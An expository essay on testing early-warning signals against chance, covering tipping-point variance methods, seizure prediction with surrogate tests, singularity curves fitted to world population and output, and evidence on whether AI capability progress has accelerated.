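Some newer methods try to reduce false alarms by asking for more than an upward trend. Near a tipping point, theory predicts that variance will rise faster and faster. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tests for this by comparing a straight line with the curve

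V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where V is the variance, u is a slowly changing condition such as grazing pressure, and u_c is the estimated tipping point. The constants a, b and γ set the size, starting level and steepness of the rise. The method, called TIPMOC, fits both models again after each new value of u. It raises an alarm when the curve is better by a wide margin three times in a row, after a penalty for its extra parameters.

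Masuda ran 100 simulations of each of seven set-ups with a tipping point. TIPMOC gave a warning in 93 to 100 of the runs for each set-up. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a tipping point. In one of these two systems, variance rose steadily because of the noise alone. The average Kendall's tau there was 0.87, higher than in any of the seven set-ups that did tip, so an alarm based on tau would have given its strongest warning for a system with no tipping point.

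Zero false alarms in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The steadily rising variance was also an easy test, because TIPMOC uses a straight line as its alternative to a tipping point. If the standard deviation of the noise had risen in a straight line instead, the variance, which is its square, would have accelerated without any tipping point. TIPMOC was much worse at locating the tipping point. Depending on the set-up, between 21 and 91 percent of its estimates were off by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting conditions to the true value. Masuda has not applied TIPMOC to real data, and it needs about 100 measurements at each level of stress, which few ecological records contain.

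Observing many places at once can reduce the number of measurements needed over time. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* compares each place with its own earlier average, then calculates the variance of these differences across the network. This prevents permanent differences between places from hiding the signal. A statistical test then checks whether the variance has begun to rise more steeply. In simulations on 40 networks, the test detected steepening in at least 85 percent of the networks under eight of ten sets of conditions, and in 60 percent under the hardest. Ordinary spatial variance detected it in 20 percent or fewer when the links between places weakened.

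A version that repeats the test as each new measurement arrives had similar success. But its false alarm rate over a monitoring period can exceed the 5 percent set for each test because of the look-elsewhere effect.

Requiring a warning signal to accelerate may not remove the selection bias either. A chance collapse ends with a sudden large swing in population size, which can make variance rise faster just before the threshold. One could test this directly by applying these methods to populations like the 266 that collapsed in a constant environment, and to the thousands that survived in that environment.

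## Brain signals before epileptic seizures

Early research on predicting epileptic seizures had the same weakness as many studies of population collapse. Researchers looked for patterns in recordings from before seizures without checking how often the same patterns appeared when no seizure followed.

In a seizure, large numbers of brain cells fire in abnormal synchrony. Almost 1 percent of people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control it in about 30 percent of them. *Seizure prediction*, a 2018 review by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, describes the unpredictability of seizures as central to the burden of drug-resistant epilepsy. A few minutes' warning would let a patient get off a staircase or out of the water, and might give an implanted device time to stop the seizure.

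Most attempts to predict seizures use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, often from electrodes placed inside the skull before surgery. For almost 40 years, neuroscientists thought that a seizure began only seconds before its symptoms. The review *Prediction of epileptic seizures* (2002) cites "mounting evidence" that seizures develop over minutes to hours.

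### Good results on short recordings

Researchers typically calculated a measure of the EEG in a window that moved along the recording, and counted an alarm whenever the measure crossed a threshold. Many of these measures came from chaos theory. The effective correlation dimension estimates how complex the signal is, and researchers treated a drop as the warning. The similarity index compares the current signal with a reference stretch from a seizure-free period. *Seizure anticipation in human neocortical partial epilepsy*, which used the similarity index, reports changes before 83 percent of 41 seizures, an average of 7.5 minutes ahead.

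*Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) lists 14 studies published between 1998 and 2003. Eleven reported a sensitivity (the share of seizures preceded by an alarm) of at least 81 percent. But seven of the 14 had no seizure-free recordings, so they could not report a false alarm rate.

Results for the effective correlation dimension got worse as the data grew. In 1998 it gave a warning before 94 percent of 16 seizures, and in 2001 before 47 percent of 95. Maiwald and colleagues then tested it on 88 seizures in 21 patients, with at least 24 hours of seizure-free recording for each patient, and found a sensitivity of 13 to 30 percent. The similarity index did best of the three methods they tested, with a sensitivity of 21 to 42 percent and 1 to 3.6 false alarms a day.

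Even 3.6 false alarms a day would be too many outside a hospital. Patients whose epilepsy resists drugs have about three seizures a month on average, though they have many more when doctors reduce their medication for monitoring. If a device predicted all three seizures in a month but also gave 3.6 false alarms a day, 97 percent of its alarms would be false.

Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues (2003), in *On the predictability of seizures*, noted that most studies reporting a pre-seizure state had used short, selected recordings. In 2007 Mormann and Andrzejak reviewed the field with Elger and Lehnertz, who had published the 94 percent result. They found that the literature did not establish whether seizures were predictable. According to Kuhlmann and colleagues, the review also pointed out fundamental flaws in the methods behind earlier claims of better-than-chance prediction.

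Algorithms also failed on data their designers had not seen. In 2007 and 2009, organisers of two prediction contests gave entrants continuous recordings from three patients and held back part of the data for testing. There were fewer than ten entrants, and none did better than chance.

### Randomising the seizure times

Long recordings don't remove the need for a comparison, because an analyst can still search many electrodes, measures and thresholds. Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues (2003), in *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test*, proposed a surrogate test that leaves the EEG alone and moves the seizures:

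1. Calculate the measure for the whole recording, and score how well it separates the periods before seizures from the rest.
2. List the intervals between seizures, including the one from the start of the recording to the first seizure.
3. Shuffle the intervals and lay them end to end to get a set of false seizure times.
4. Score the unchanged measure against the false times, repeating every choice of electrode or threshold.
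5. Do this 19 times and see whether the real seizure times give the highest score.

Suppose seizures occur at hours 10, 14, 38 and 50. The intervals are 10, 4, 24 and 12 hours. Shuffling them into the order 24, 12, 10 and 4 puts the false seizures at hours 24, 36, 46 and 50.

Andrzejak and colleagues tested a nonlinear measure in patients with temporal lobe epilepsy by comparing its score for the real seizure times with its scores for 19 sets of surrogate times. The real times gave a high score, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a pre-seizure state, but it was well within the range of the surrogate scores.

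The false seizures must have the same intervals between them as the real ones because seizures often come in clusters. If five seizures occur in one afternoon and the measure happens to be low all day, it will be low before all five. Five false seizures scattered over a week would rarely all coincide with low values, so an ordinary slow change in the measure would look like a precursor.

However, shuffling does not preserve the time of day at which seizures occur. Suppose a patient has most seizures in the morning and the measure follows the sleep-wake cycle. The measure will then differ before seizures, but only because of the time of day. The false seizures fall at all hours and will not show this difference, so the test will give a significant result. Moving each seizure by a whole number of days would avoid the problem.

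The method also needs at least four seizures to produce 19 different surrogates, because three intervals can be arranged in only six ways, including the original order. Gaps in the recording rule out some arrangements. The last false seizure always falls at the time of the last real one, as at hour 50 in the example, because the intervals add up to the same total in any order.

### Randomising the measure instead

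Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues (2004), in *Measure profile surrogates*, kept the seizure times and randomised the measure. They had a five-day recording of one patient with ten seizures. From it they calculated two measures of synchrony between neighbouring electrodes, called mean phase coherence and event synchronisation, for each of 18 electrode pairs. They made each surrogate as follows:

1. Take the values of the measure, one for every 20 seconds or so, and shuffle them, leaving gaps in the recording where they are.
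2. Swap pairs of values, as Schreiber and Schmitz did with financial returns, until the autocorrelation is close to that of the real measure. Occasionally accept a swap that makes the match worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
3. Score the result against the real seizure times.

The swapping kept exactly the same values and approximately preserved their autocorrelation for time differences of up to 26 hours. Kreuz and colleagues chose 26 hours because the measure had a daily rhythm at some electrode pairs.

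Without this constraint, almost any measure could look predictive. The researchers compared the four hours before each seizure with seizure-free periods, and those four hours contained about 700 values. In a fully shuffled series, the average of 700 values varies about a twenty-sixth as much as a single value. A real measure with slow swings can stay high or low for all four hours, so it would easily outperform the shuffled series.

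These surrogates also don't control for the time of day. They contain a daily rhythm, but it can peak at any hour. If the patient's seizures and the real measure both depend on the time of day, the real measure will still predict seizures better than the surrogates, even if that is their only connection.

For each pair, the researchers compared the real score with those of 19 surrogates. The real score was better than all 19 at nine of the 18 pairs for mean phase coherence, and at five for event synchronisation. Chance would produce about one such pair on average. If the pairs were independent, it would produce five or more only about 0.2 percent of the time. The researchers checked this assumption and found little correlation between most pairs.

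Kreuz and colleagues then compared the best pair for each measure with the best pair in each surrogate set. Mean phase coherence was still significant, but event synchronisation was not. The result for event synchronisation therefore depends on whether the analyst looks for many local effects or one strong one. They warn that this choice is itself a degree of freedom, and they do not treat their results from one patient as proof of a pre-seizure state.

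### A device in alarm 30 percent of the time

A sensitivity and a false alarm rate can both look good by luck. Maiwald and colleagues calculate what a random predictor would achieve. If it raises F alarms an hour, and an alarm counts as correct when a seizure follows within a window of h hours, its expected sensitivity is

S = 1 − e^(−Fh)

With one alarm an hour and a 50-minute window, random alarms would catch 57 percent of seizures. Alarms at regular hourly intervals would catch 83 percent, because their windows never overlap.

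The share of time spent in alarm is often easier to interpret than the number of false alarms. A device that gives one false alarm a day is in alarm 30 percent of the time if each alarm lasts 7.2 hours, even though one a day may seem acceptable.

Suppose that a device is in alarm 30 percent of the time, at moments unrelated to the seizures. Each seizure then has a 0.3 probability of occurring during an alarm. If the N seizures are independent, the probability of catching at least k of them is

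P = Σ C(N, j) × 0.3^j × 0.7^(N−j), summed over j = k, ..., N

| Seizures | Expected by chance | Needed to pass the 5 percent test | Sensitivity needed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 100% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 60% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 9 | 14 | 47% | 4.0% |

A device that catches five of ten seizures has a sensitivity of 50 percent, but this random device would do at least as well 15 percent of the time. The sensitivity needed to beat chance would be higher if the seizures came in clusters, because a single long alarm could catch several.

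### Useless predictors that beat the formula

The random-predictor formula assumes that alarms come independently and at a constant average rate. In *Seizure prediction*, Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009) simulated a predictor that breaks these assumptions and has no information about coming seizures. They tested it on 100,000 simulated patients, each with 15 seizures between 2 and 14 hours apart. After each seizure, the predictor raised no alarms for about 7 to 10 hours, then began raising them at random. An alarm counted as correct if a seizure followed within an hour.

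This useless predictor beat the formula's 5 percent threshold in almost 80 percent of the simulated patients. Its long periods without alarms lowered the average false alarm rate, which the formula uses to estimate how many seizures a predictor would catch by chance. But seizures at the end of long intervals occurred when alarms were frequent, so the predictor caught many more than the formula estimated.

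Real predictors can similarly raise no alarms for a while after a seizure, partly because the seizure alters the EEG for some time. Some published algorithms also made alarms unlikely during this period because of how they used the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly similar states of a system move apart. After each seizure, they selected groups of electrodes whose exponents had just diverged, then treated a return to similar values as the warning, and that return takes time.

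The researchers solved this problem by randomising the alarms while keeping the long first interval after each seizure. The useless predictor then beat all 19 surrogates in 4.0 percent of patients, close to the intended 5 percent. The test also detected real predictions in roughly 80 percent of patients when these made up about a quarter of all alarms.

The formula gave too many false positives, in up to 10.5 percent of patients, even when the predictor met all of the formula's assumptions. This happened because an analyst has to estimate the false alarm rate from a limited recording, and if that estimate is too low, the chance level will be too low as well.

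Surrogates do not help if the analyst compares results selectively. Andrzejak and colleagues describe a 2005 study of ten patients that used seizure-time surrogates but reported the full range of surrogate scores for only one patient, the one with the highest real score. For the others, it gave only the average surrogate score. The real score was above that average in eight of the ten patients. If a useless predictor is equally likely to score above or below the average, it would do at least this well in 5.5 percent of such studies.

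### Critical slowing down before seizures

If a seizure were a tipping point that the brain approached gradually, the variance and autocorrelation of brain signals should rise beforehand. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, looked for this rise in 2,056 hours of recordings from inside the skulls of 28 patients. They compared both indicators in the four hours before 105 seizures with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. They repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times.

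Of 1,647 recording sites, 235 passed the surrogate test for autocorrelation and 190 passed it for variance. About 82 would pass each test by chance at the 5 percent level. The excess is hard to interpret because sites in the same brain share seizure times and some of their activity. At most of the sites that passed, the indicators were lower before seizures, whereas slowing would raise them. After the researchers allowed for the uneven placement of electrodes, only two or three patients had signs of slowing, at 1 to 2 percent of their sites.

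The indicators varied mainly with a period of about 24 hours, and changes over less than four hours contributed little. The cycle of sleep and waking could therefore hide slowing before a seizure or be mistaken for it. Seizures in the whole group were spread fairly evenly over the day, but one patient's few seizures can easily fall at similar hours.

The patients had an average of 3.75 seizures each, so at least one had three or fewer. Three seizures allow only six orders, too few for 19 different surrogates, and the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. This makes the number of sites that passed less reliable, but it gives no reason to expect that most of them would change in the wrong direction.

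Other researchers have reported slowing on longer timescales. *Critical slowing down governs the onset of epileptic seizures*, a conference abstract about one patient, reports that both indicators had strong daily and weekly rhythms, but that seizures were not necessarily linked to these. The seizures were strongly linked to rhythms of about 16 hours and 11 days, and occurred in a narrow part of the cycle in which autocorrelation was rising. Because these two rhythms were selected from several, a surrogate test would have to repeat the selection on the synthetic data.

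In *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*, Maturana, Meisel and colleagues studied long recordings from 14 patients. Seizure risk was associated with signs of slowing combined with epileptiform discharges, which are brief abnormal bursts of activity between seizures. The signs of slowing fluctuated over hours to days, too slowly for a standard hospital recording to capture.

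These results do not directly contradict those of Wilkat and colleagues, whose recordings averaged about three days per patient, so most were too short to contain an 11-day rhythm. The two sides also disagree more about what the data mean than about the data themselves. A slow rhythm could raise both the autocorrelation and the risk of a seizure without the brain approaching a tipping point. To establish that slowing itself is informative, researchers would have to show that adding it improves forecasts that already use the rhythm and the discharges.

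### The implanted warning device

The best evidence that some seizures are predictable comes from a trial published in 2013, which Kuhlmann and colleagues describe. In 15 patients, surgeons implanted electrodes connected to a transmitter in the chest. A hand-held unit analysed the signals and showed a light for high, moderate or low risk. Eleven patients completed the first phase, in which the device only recorded. Nine of them had enough seizures for the researchers to develop and assess a personal algorithm for each. The device then ran these algorithms in real time for four months.

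Prediction was better than chance in all nine patients. For six of them, the device caught 54 to 71 percent of seizures and showed high risk for 15 to 41 percent of the time. Kuhlmann and colleagues call the results for the other three excellent, but applying the calculation for random alarms to each patient shows how much the strength of the evidence differs:

| Sensitivity | Seizures | Time at high risk | Probability that random warnings would do as well |
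|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 13 | 27% | About 1 in 40,000 |
| 100% | 3 | 31% | About 1 in 34 |
| 100% | 3 | 3% | About 1 in 37,000 |

The second patient's perfect score is weak evidence by itself, because a device that showed high risk almost a third of the time could catch three seizures by luck. The third patient's identical score is much more convincing because the device rarely showed high risk. These calculations assume that the seizures were independent, and all the probabilities would be higher if the seizures came in clusters.

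Since the researchers fixed the algorithms before the test period, they could not adjust them to fit the seizures that occurred during it. The main limitation is that the study had only nine patients. They were also a selected group, so the results do not show how many people with epilepsy could benefit. The review links poor performance to frequent seizures and to long-term changes in seizure frequency.

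A later contest used recordings from three patients in the trial whose seizures had been hard to predict. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. In a similar contest two years earlier, which used data from people and dogs, the best algorithm reached 0.84, and its performance fell by only 8 percent on a much larger dataset. More than 1,200 people took part in the two contests, so some of the top scores may have been partly luck. The organisers also used separate ten-minute clips, which are less useful than continuous recordings for estimating how often a device would give false alarms in daily life.

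Many newer predictors use machine learning, which makes the choice of test data important. Shafiezadeh et al. (2024) warn that researchers usually split data randomly into training and test sets. Two clips recorded minutes apart before the same seizure can then end up in different sets, and a model that has learned to recognise that hour of recording will seem to have predicted the seizure. Testing on later seizures, or on other patients, prevents this.

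### Cycles in seizure risk

Implanted devices can record for months or years, long enough to show when a person's seizures tend to occur. In *Seizure forecasting*, Baud, Proix and colleagues credit trials of these devices with discovering that seizures follow cycles. The cycles can last many days, like the 11-day rhythm in the conference abstract, and their length can vary between patients.

A cycle gives a forecast of risk instead of an alarm for a particular seizure. Suppose someone has three seizures a month, and 60 percent of them fall in the riskiest 30 percent of days. Seizures would then average 0.2 a day on those nine days and about 0.06 a day on the other 21. A patient could use this to decide when to swim or drive, even though most high-risk days would pass without a seizure.

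To test for a cycle, an analyst can give each seizure an angle θ for its position in the cycle and calculate

R = |Σ e^(iθ)| / N

R is 1 if all N seizures occur at the same point in the cycle, and close to 0 if they are spread evenly around it. If the seizures are independent and follow no cycle, the probability of getting a value of at least R is roughly e^(−NR²). With 20 seizures, R therefore has to reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5 percent level. But if the 20 seizures came in five tight clusters, they would provide only about five independent observations, and the threshold would be about 0.77.

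Shuffling the intervals between seizures preserves some of this clustering, so it gives a fairer threshold than the formula. The forecast has to use only past data, because a cycle fitted to the whole recording contains information about the seizures it is supposed to predict.

A forecast based on cycles can beat random alarms without detecting any change in the brain just before a seizure. Kuhlmann and colleagues note that a random predictor can be adjusted for the times of day when a patient's seizures usually occur. Adjusting it for longer cycles as well would show whether the EEG contains a separate warning.

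## Dates of infinite growth fitted to world population and output

Some forecasters have fitted the history of world population and economic output with curves that become infinite on a particular date. They have only one history to work with, whereas seizure researchers can test a forecast on dozens of seizures.

The best-known date is Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960. They assumed that people who can communicate work together against nature, so that a larger population grows faster:

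dN/dt = a N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are positive constants. Under this equation N becomes infinite after a finite time. The researchers fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. The exponent is close to 1, so the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

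The table compares the formula with a null model in which the population keeps growing at its average rate from 1927 to 1960, about 1.2 percent a year. All figures are in billions. The actual populations up to 1987 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Year | 1960 formula | Constant growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
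| 1974 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The formula did well for more than 30 years. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the formula's schedule in 1994. Anyone who stopped checking then would have counted this as a successful prospective test. By 2020 the formula's forecast was more than three times too high, while the constant-growth forecast was only about 20 percent too low.

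The 1960 forecast applied only if growth continued as it had for two millennia, and the researchers wanted to prevent that by roughly halving the birth rate. The forecast's failure is therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating the trend than against the description of past growth.

Slower growth postpones the date of infinite growth but doesn't remove it. In the formula, the growth rate is k divided by the remaining time, so when k is near 1, the remaining time is about 1 divided by the growth rate. At the peak rate of 2.1 percent, around 1970, the date was 48 years away. At 1 percent, roughly the rate in 2020, it was a century away. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits the population record reasonably well.

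### A singularity around 2052

Johansen and Sornette, proponents of the log-periodic model of crashes, fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock indices. A plain power law fitted to population from year 0 to 1998 became infinite in 2078. Adding log-periodic oscillations moved the date to 2056 and cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. A second solution gave 2079.

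To check the date, they refitted the curve to eight versions of the data, most with up to three points missing from one end. They excluded the version that ended in 1970 because its result was clearly different, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The excluded version was the nearest thing in the study to a forecast of later data.

For world output and most of the stock indices, they chose several dates between 2030 and 2060 and found that a power law fitted acceptably with each. An extended log-periodic formula, fitted to the Dow Jones index since 1790, gave 2053. That date falls within that range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had discarded most of the Dow fits for having parameters outside the limits they set.

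The only null model in Johansen and Sornette's main text is exponential growth, which they reject because the data curve upward on a logarithmic scale. They do not compare the oscillations with synthetic series. The best population fit contains about 3.6 cycles, more than summed noise typically produces, but the first 1.3 cycles span 1,500 years and include only four data points. Johansen and Sornette also note that statistical models generated many of the historical population figures. Errors in such figures persist from one date to the next, which can produce slow waves.

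They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They attributed the slowdown to friction and the finite size of the system, which smooth out any real singularity, and took it as a sign that the transition had begun. The claim is hard to refute because both faster and slower growth would be consistent with it.

### Randomness inside the growth process

A more rigorous attempt is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. It models gross world product Y, the total output of the world economy, as

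dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW

The term with s represents reinvestment, δ is growth or depreciation from other causes, and σ dW is a random shock at every instant. B determines how the growth rate depends on the economy's size. If B is 0, the average growth rate is constant. If B and s are positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster and can reach infinity in finite time.

The earlier fits used a smooth curve and treated deviations as errors that didn't affect later values. In this model, a shock affects all later values. If an epidemic leaves the economy 10 percent smaller, then with a B of 0.55, reinvestment contributes about 6 percent less to the growth rate, and the economy falls further below where it would have been. Takeoff can therefore come thousands of years earlier in one simulated history than in another.

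Roodman first tested the method on simulated histories with a known B. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the method in economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population. Using 36 estimates of real output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman got a B of 0.55 and a median date for infinite output of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Adding older estimates or annual data since 1950 put the median between 2041 and 2060. When the data stopped in 2000, the median was 2031, or 2022 with another economist's estimates of historical output.

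The fitted date depends heavily on what the model describes. For population alone, the median date is 2175. The model fails for output per person, where half the simulated histories reach infinity by 6600 BCE. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which is physically impossible, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In a related model, he added a natural resource that production depletes, and output surged and then collapsed.

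Observed output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. Roodman fitted the model's parameters to this same history, so the comparison is not an independent check. For each observation, Roodman therefore also fitted the model only to the earlier data, simulated 10,000 continuations, and ranked the actual value among them. If the model is right, these rankings should be spread evenly and follow no pattern.

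The rankings were high during the first century of the industrial revolution and have been low since 1960. In the fit to the whole record, they fall steadily from 1960 onward. Seven independent values would come in descending order only once in 5,040 times, though Roodman noticed this run after seeing the results. For most of the period with the best data, growth has therefore not accelerated as the model predicts.

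The paper's formal test rejects constant average growth with random shocks. However, a single lasting jump in the growth rate could also lead to that rejection, so the test does not show that growth accelerates continuously.

### Guesses about early populations

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020), the main critic of these fits, examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found almost no evidence for a continuous trend before the industrial revolution and concluded that a one-off transition fits at least as well. Much of the early data is guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

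Errors of this size can create or remove an acceleration. Take 3.3 million people in 25,000 BCE, a figure that Roodman uses in some fits, and 600 million in 1600. The growth rates before and after year 1 then depend on the population in that year:

| Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 25,000 BCE to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.018% | 0.043% |
| 450 million | 0.020% | 0.018% |

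Growth more than doubles if world population in year 1 was 300 million, the usual estimate, but does not speed up if it was 450 million. Roodman cites a historical database that puts the uncertainty for year 1 at 75 percent in either direction, so 450 million is well within the range.

Roodman tested whether the early data mattered by raising or lowering all the values in proportion to their uncertainty. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this shifts every early value in the same direction, and the acceleration is more sensitive to errors in opposite directions.

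In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mainly tests whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to infinity. He also argues that comparing the fit of two models requires specifying how their errors behave. He accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and notes that his own model, fitted to data through 1700, assigned a probability of only about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820. Episodic growth would not rule out another acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, describes history as three exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry) and extrapolates to a fourth in which output doubles within days or weeks.

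Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the population figures from year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show an acceleration. He thought removing them left the case for continuous acceleration about as strong as before, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better. He also pointed out that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

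### Why one history gives little power

Christiano treats three periods as about equally informative: before 10,000 BCE, from then until 1500, and since 1500. Three growth rates in random order have a 1 in 6 chance of rising at every step, so a test that used only their order could not reach the 5 percent threshold, however strong the real trend. With four periods the chance would be 1 in 24, which is just low enough.

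Roodman notes that published population estimates are not independent, because researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so extra data points help less than independent ones would. Separate histories of the continents would help more, but Eurasia dominates the world total, and he considers the records for Africa and the Americas too poor for this purpose.

Simulations can at least show which models we can tell apart using the data. Christiano fitted curves to simulated histories with continuous but random acceleration, and found that two curves spliced together often fitted one of these histories well. The reverse experiment would simulate histories with a few abrupt jumps, add realistic measurement errors, and count how often a model like Roodman's fits better than the true one. If that happened often, a good fit to the real record would be weak evidence of which model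 is right.

### Has AI progress sped up?

Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of renewed acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why it might be. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and still more output. This loop broke when richer societies began having fewer children, but it could resume if machines replaced human workers and researchers. A speed-up in AI itself is easier to test for, because researchers have many recent measurements, but it would not prove that the loop has resumed.

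Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the group kept the 17 that set a new record. It compared how well one straight line and two connected lines fitted these models' scores, trying 5,000 dates for the join. The best fit put the join at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

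| Estimate | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the change | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |
| New rate divided by old rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The published scores imply that a single straight line already accounts for about 94 percent of the variation. They would also imply a p-value of about 0.007 for the change if Epoch AI had fixed the date beforehand and the errors were independent, but Epoch AI searched for the best date and the errors are not independent. Such a search makes false positives more common. In a similar regression simulation that Grosso and colleagues cite, they were about four times as common at the 5 percent level. Even a fivefold increase in the p-value here would leave it below 0.05, so the search alone probably does not explain the result.

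Dependence between the points is harder to correct for. If the index overrates one AI model, the next few may not count as records, so the error affects several points. Epoch AI refit both trend models to 2,000 random resamples of the records, and the two-line model did better in 80 to 90 percent of them, depending on the criterion. This measures how stable the result is. Measuring the false positive rate would require simulating AI models that improve at a constant rate, then selecting records and running the search in the same way on each simulation.

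The index's scale is another problem. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point. Different assumptions could stretch the lower part of such a scale and turn a bend into a straight line.

Time horizons have more natural units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. Epoch AI fitted two lines and found that growth in time horizons became 40 percent faster in October 2024, shortly after the release of the first "reasoning" model, which works through problems at length before answering. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also fits two lines, but puts the change in February or March 2024, about half a year before that release. The choice of date therefore affects which explanation looks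 plausible.

In the data that Epoch AI lists, the speed-up was still uncertain in late 2025. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, time horizons doubled about every 6.9 months. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, they doubled every 3.8 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which is consistent with any doubling time from 2.0 to 9.4 months.

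Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a constant rate and one that becomes infinite, on four measures. To reduce the role of hindsight, it fits each curve to the early data, scores its predictions for the next six months, and then refits it with one more observation.

Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit the data best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data do not establish a particular growth law. Epoch AI divided the models into these two kinds after reasoning models had appeared, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the division.

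A constant rate best fitted the fourth measure, which is based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. This measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training.
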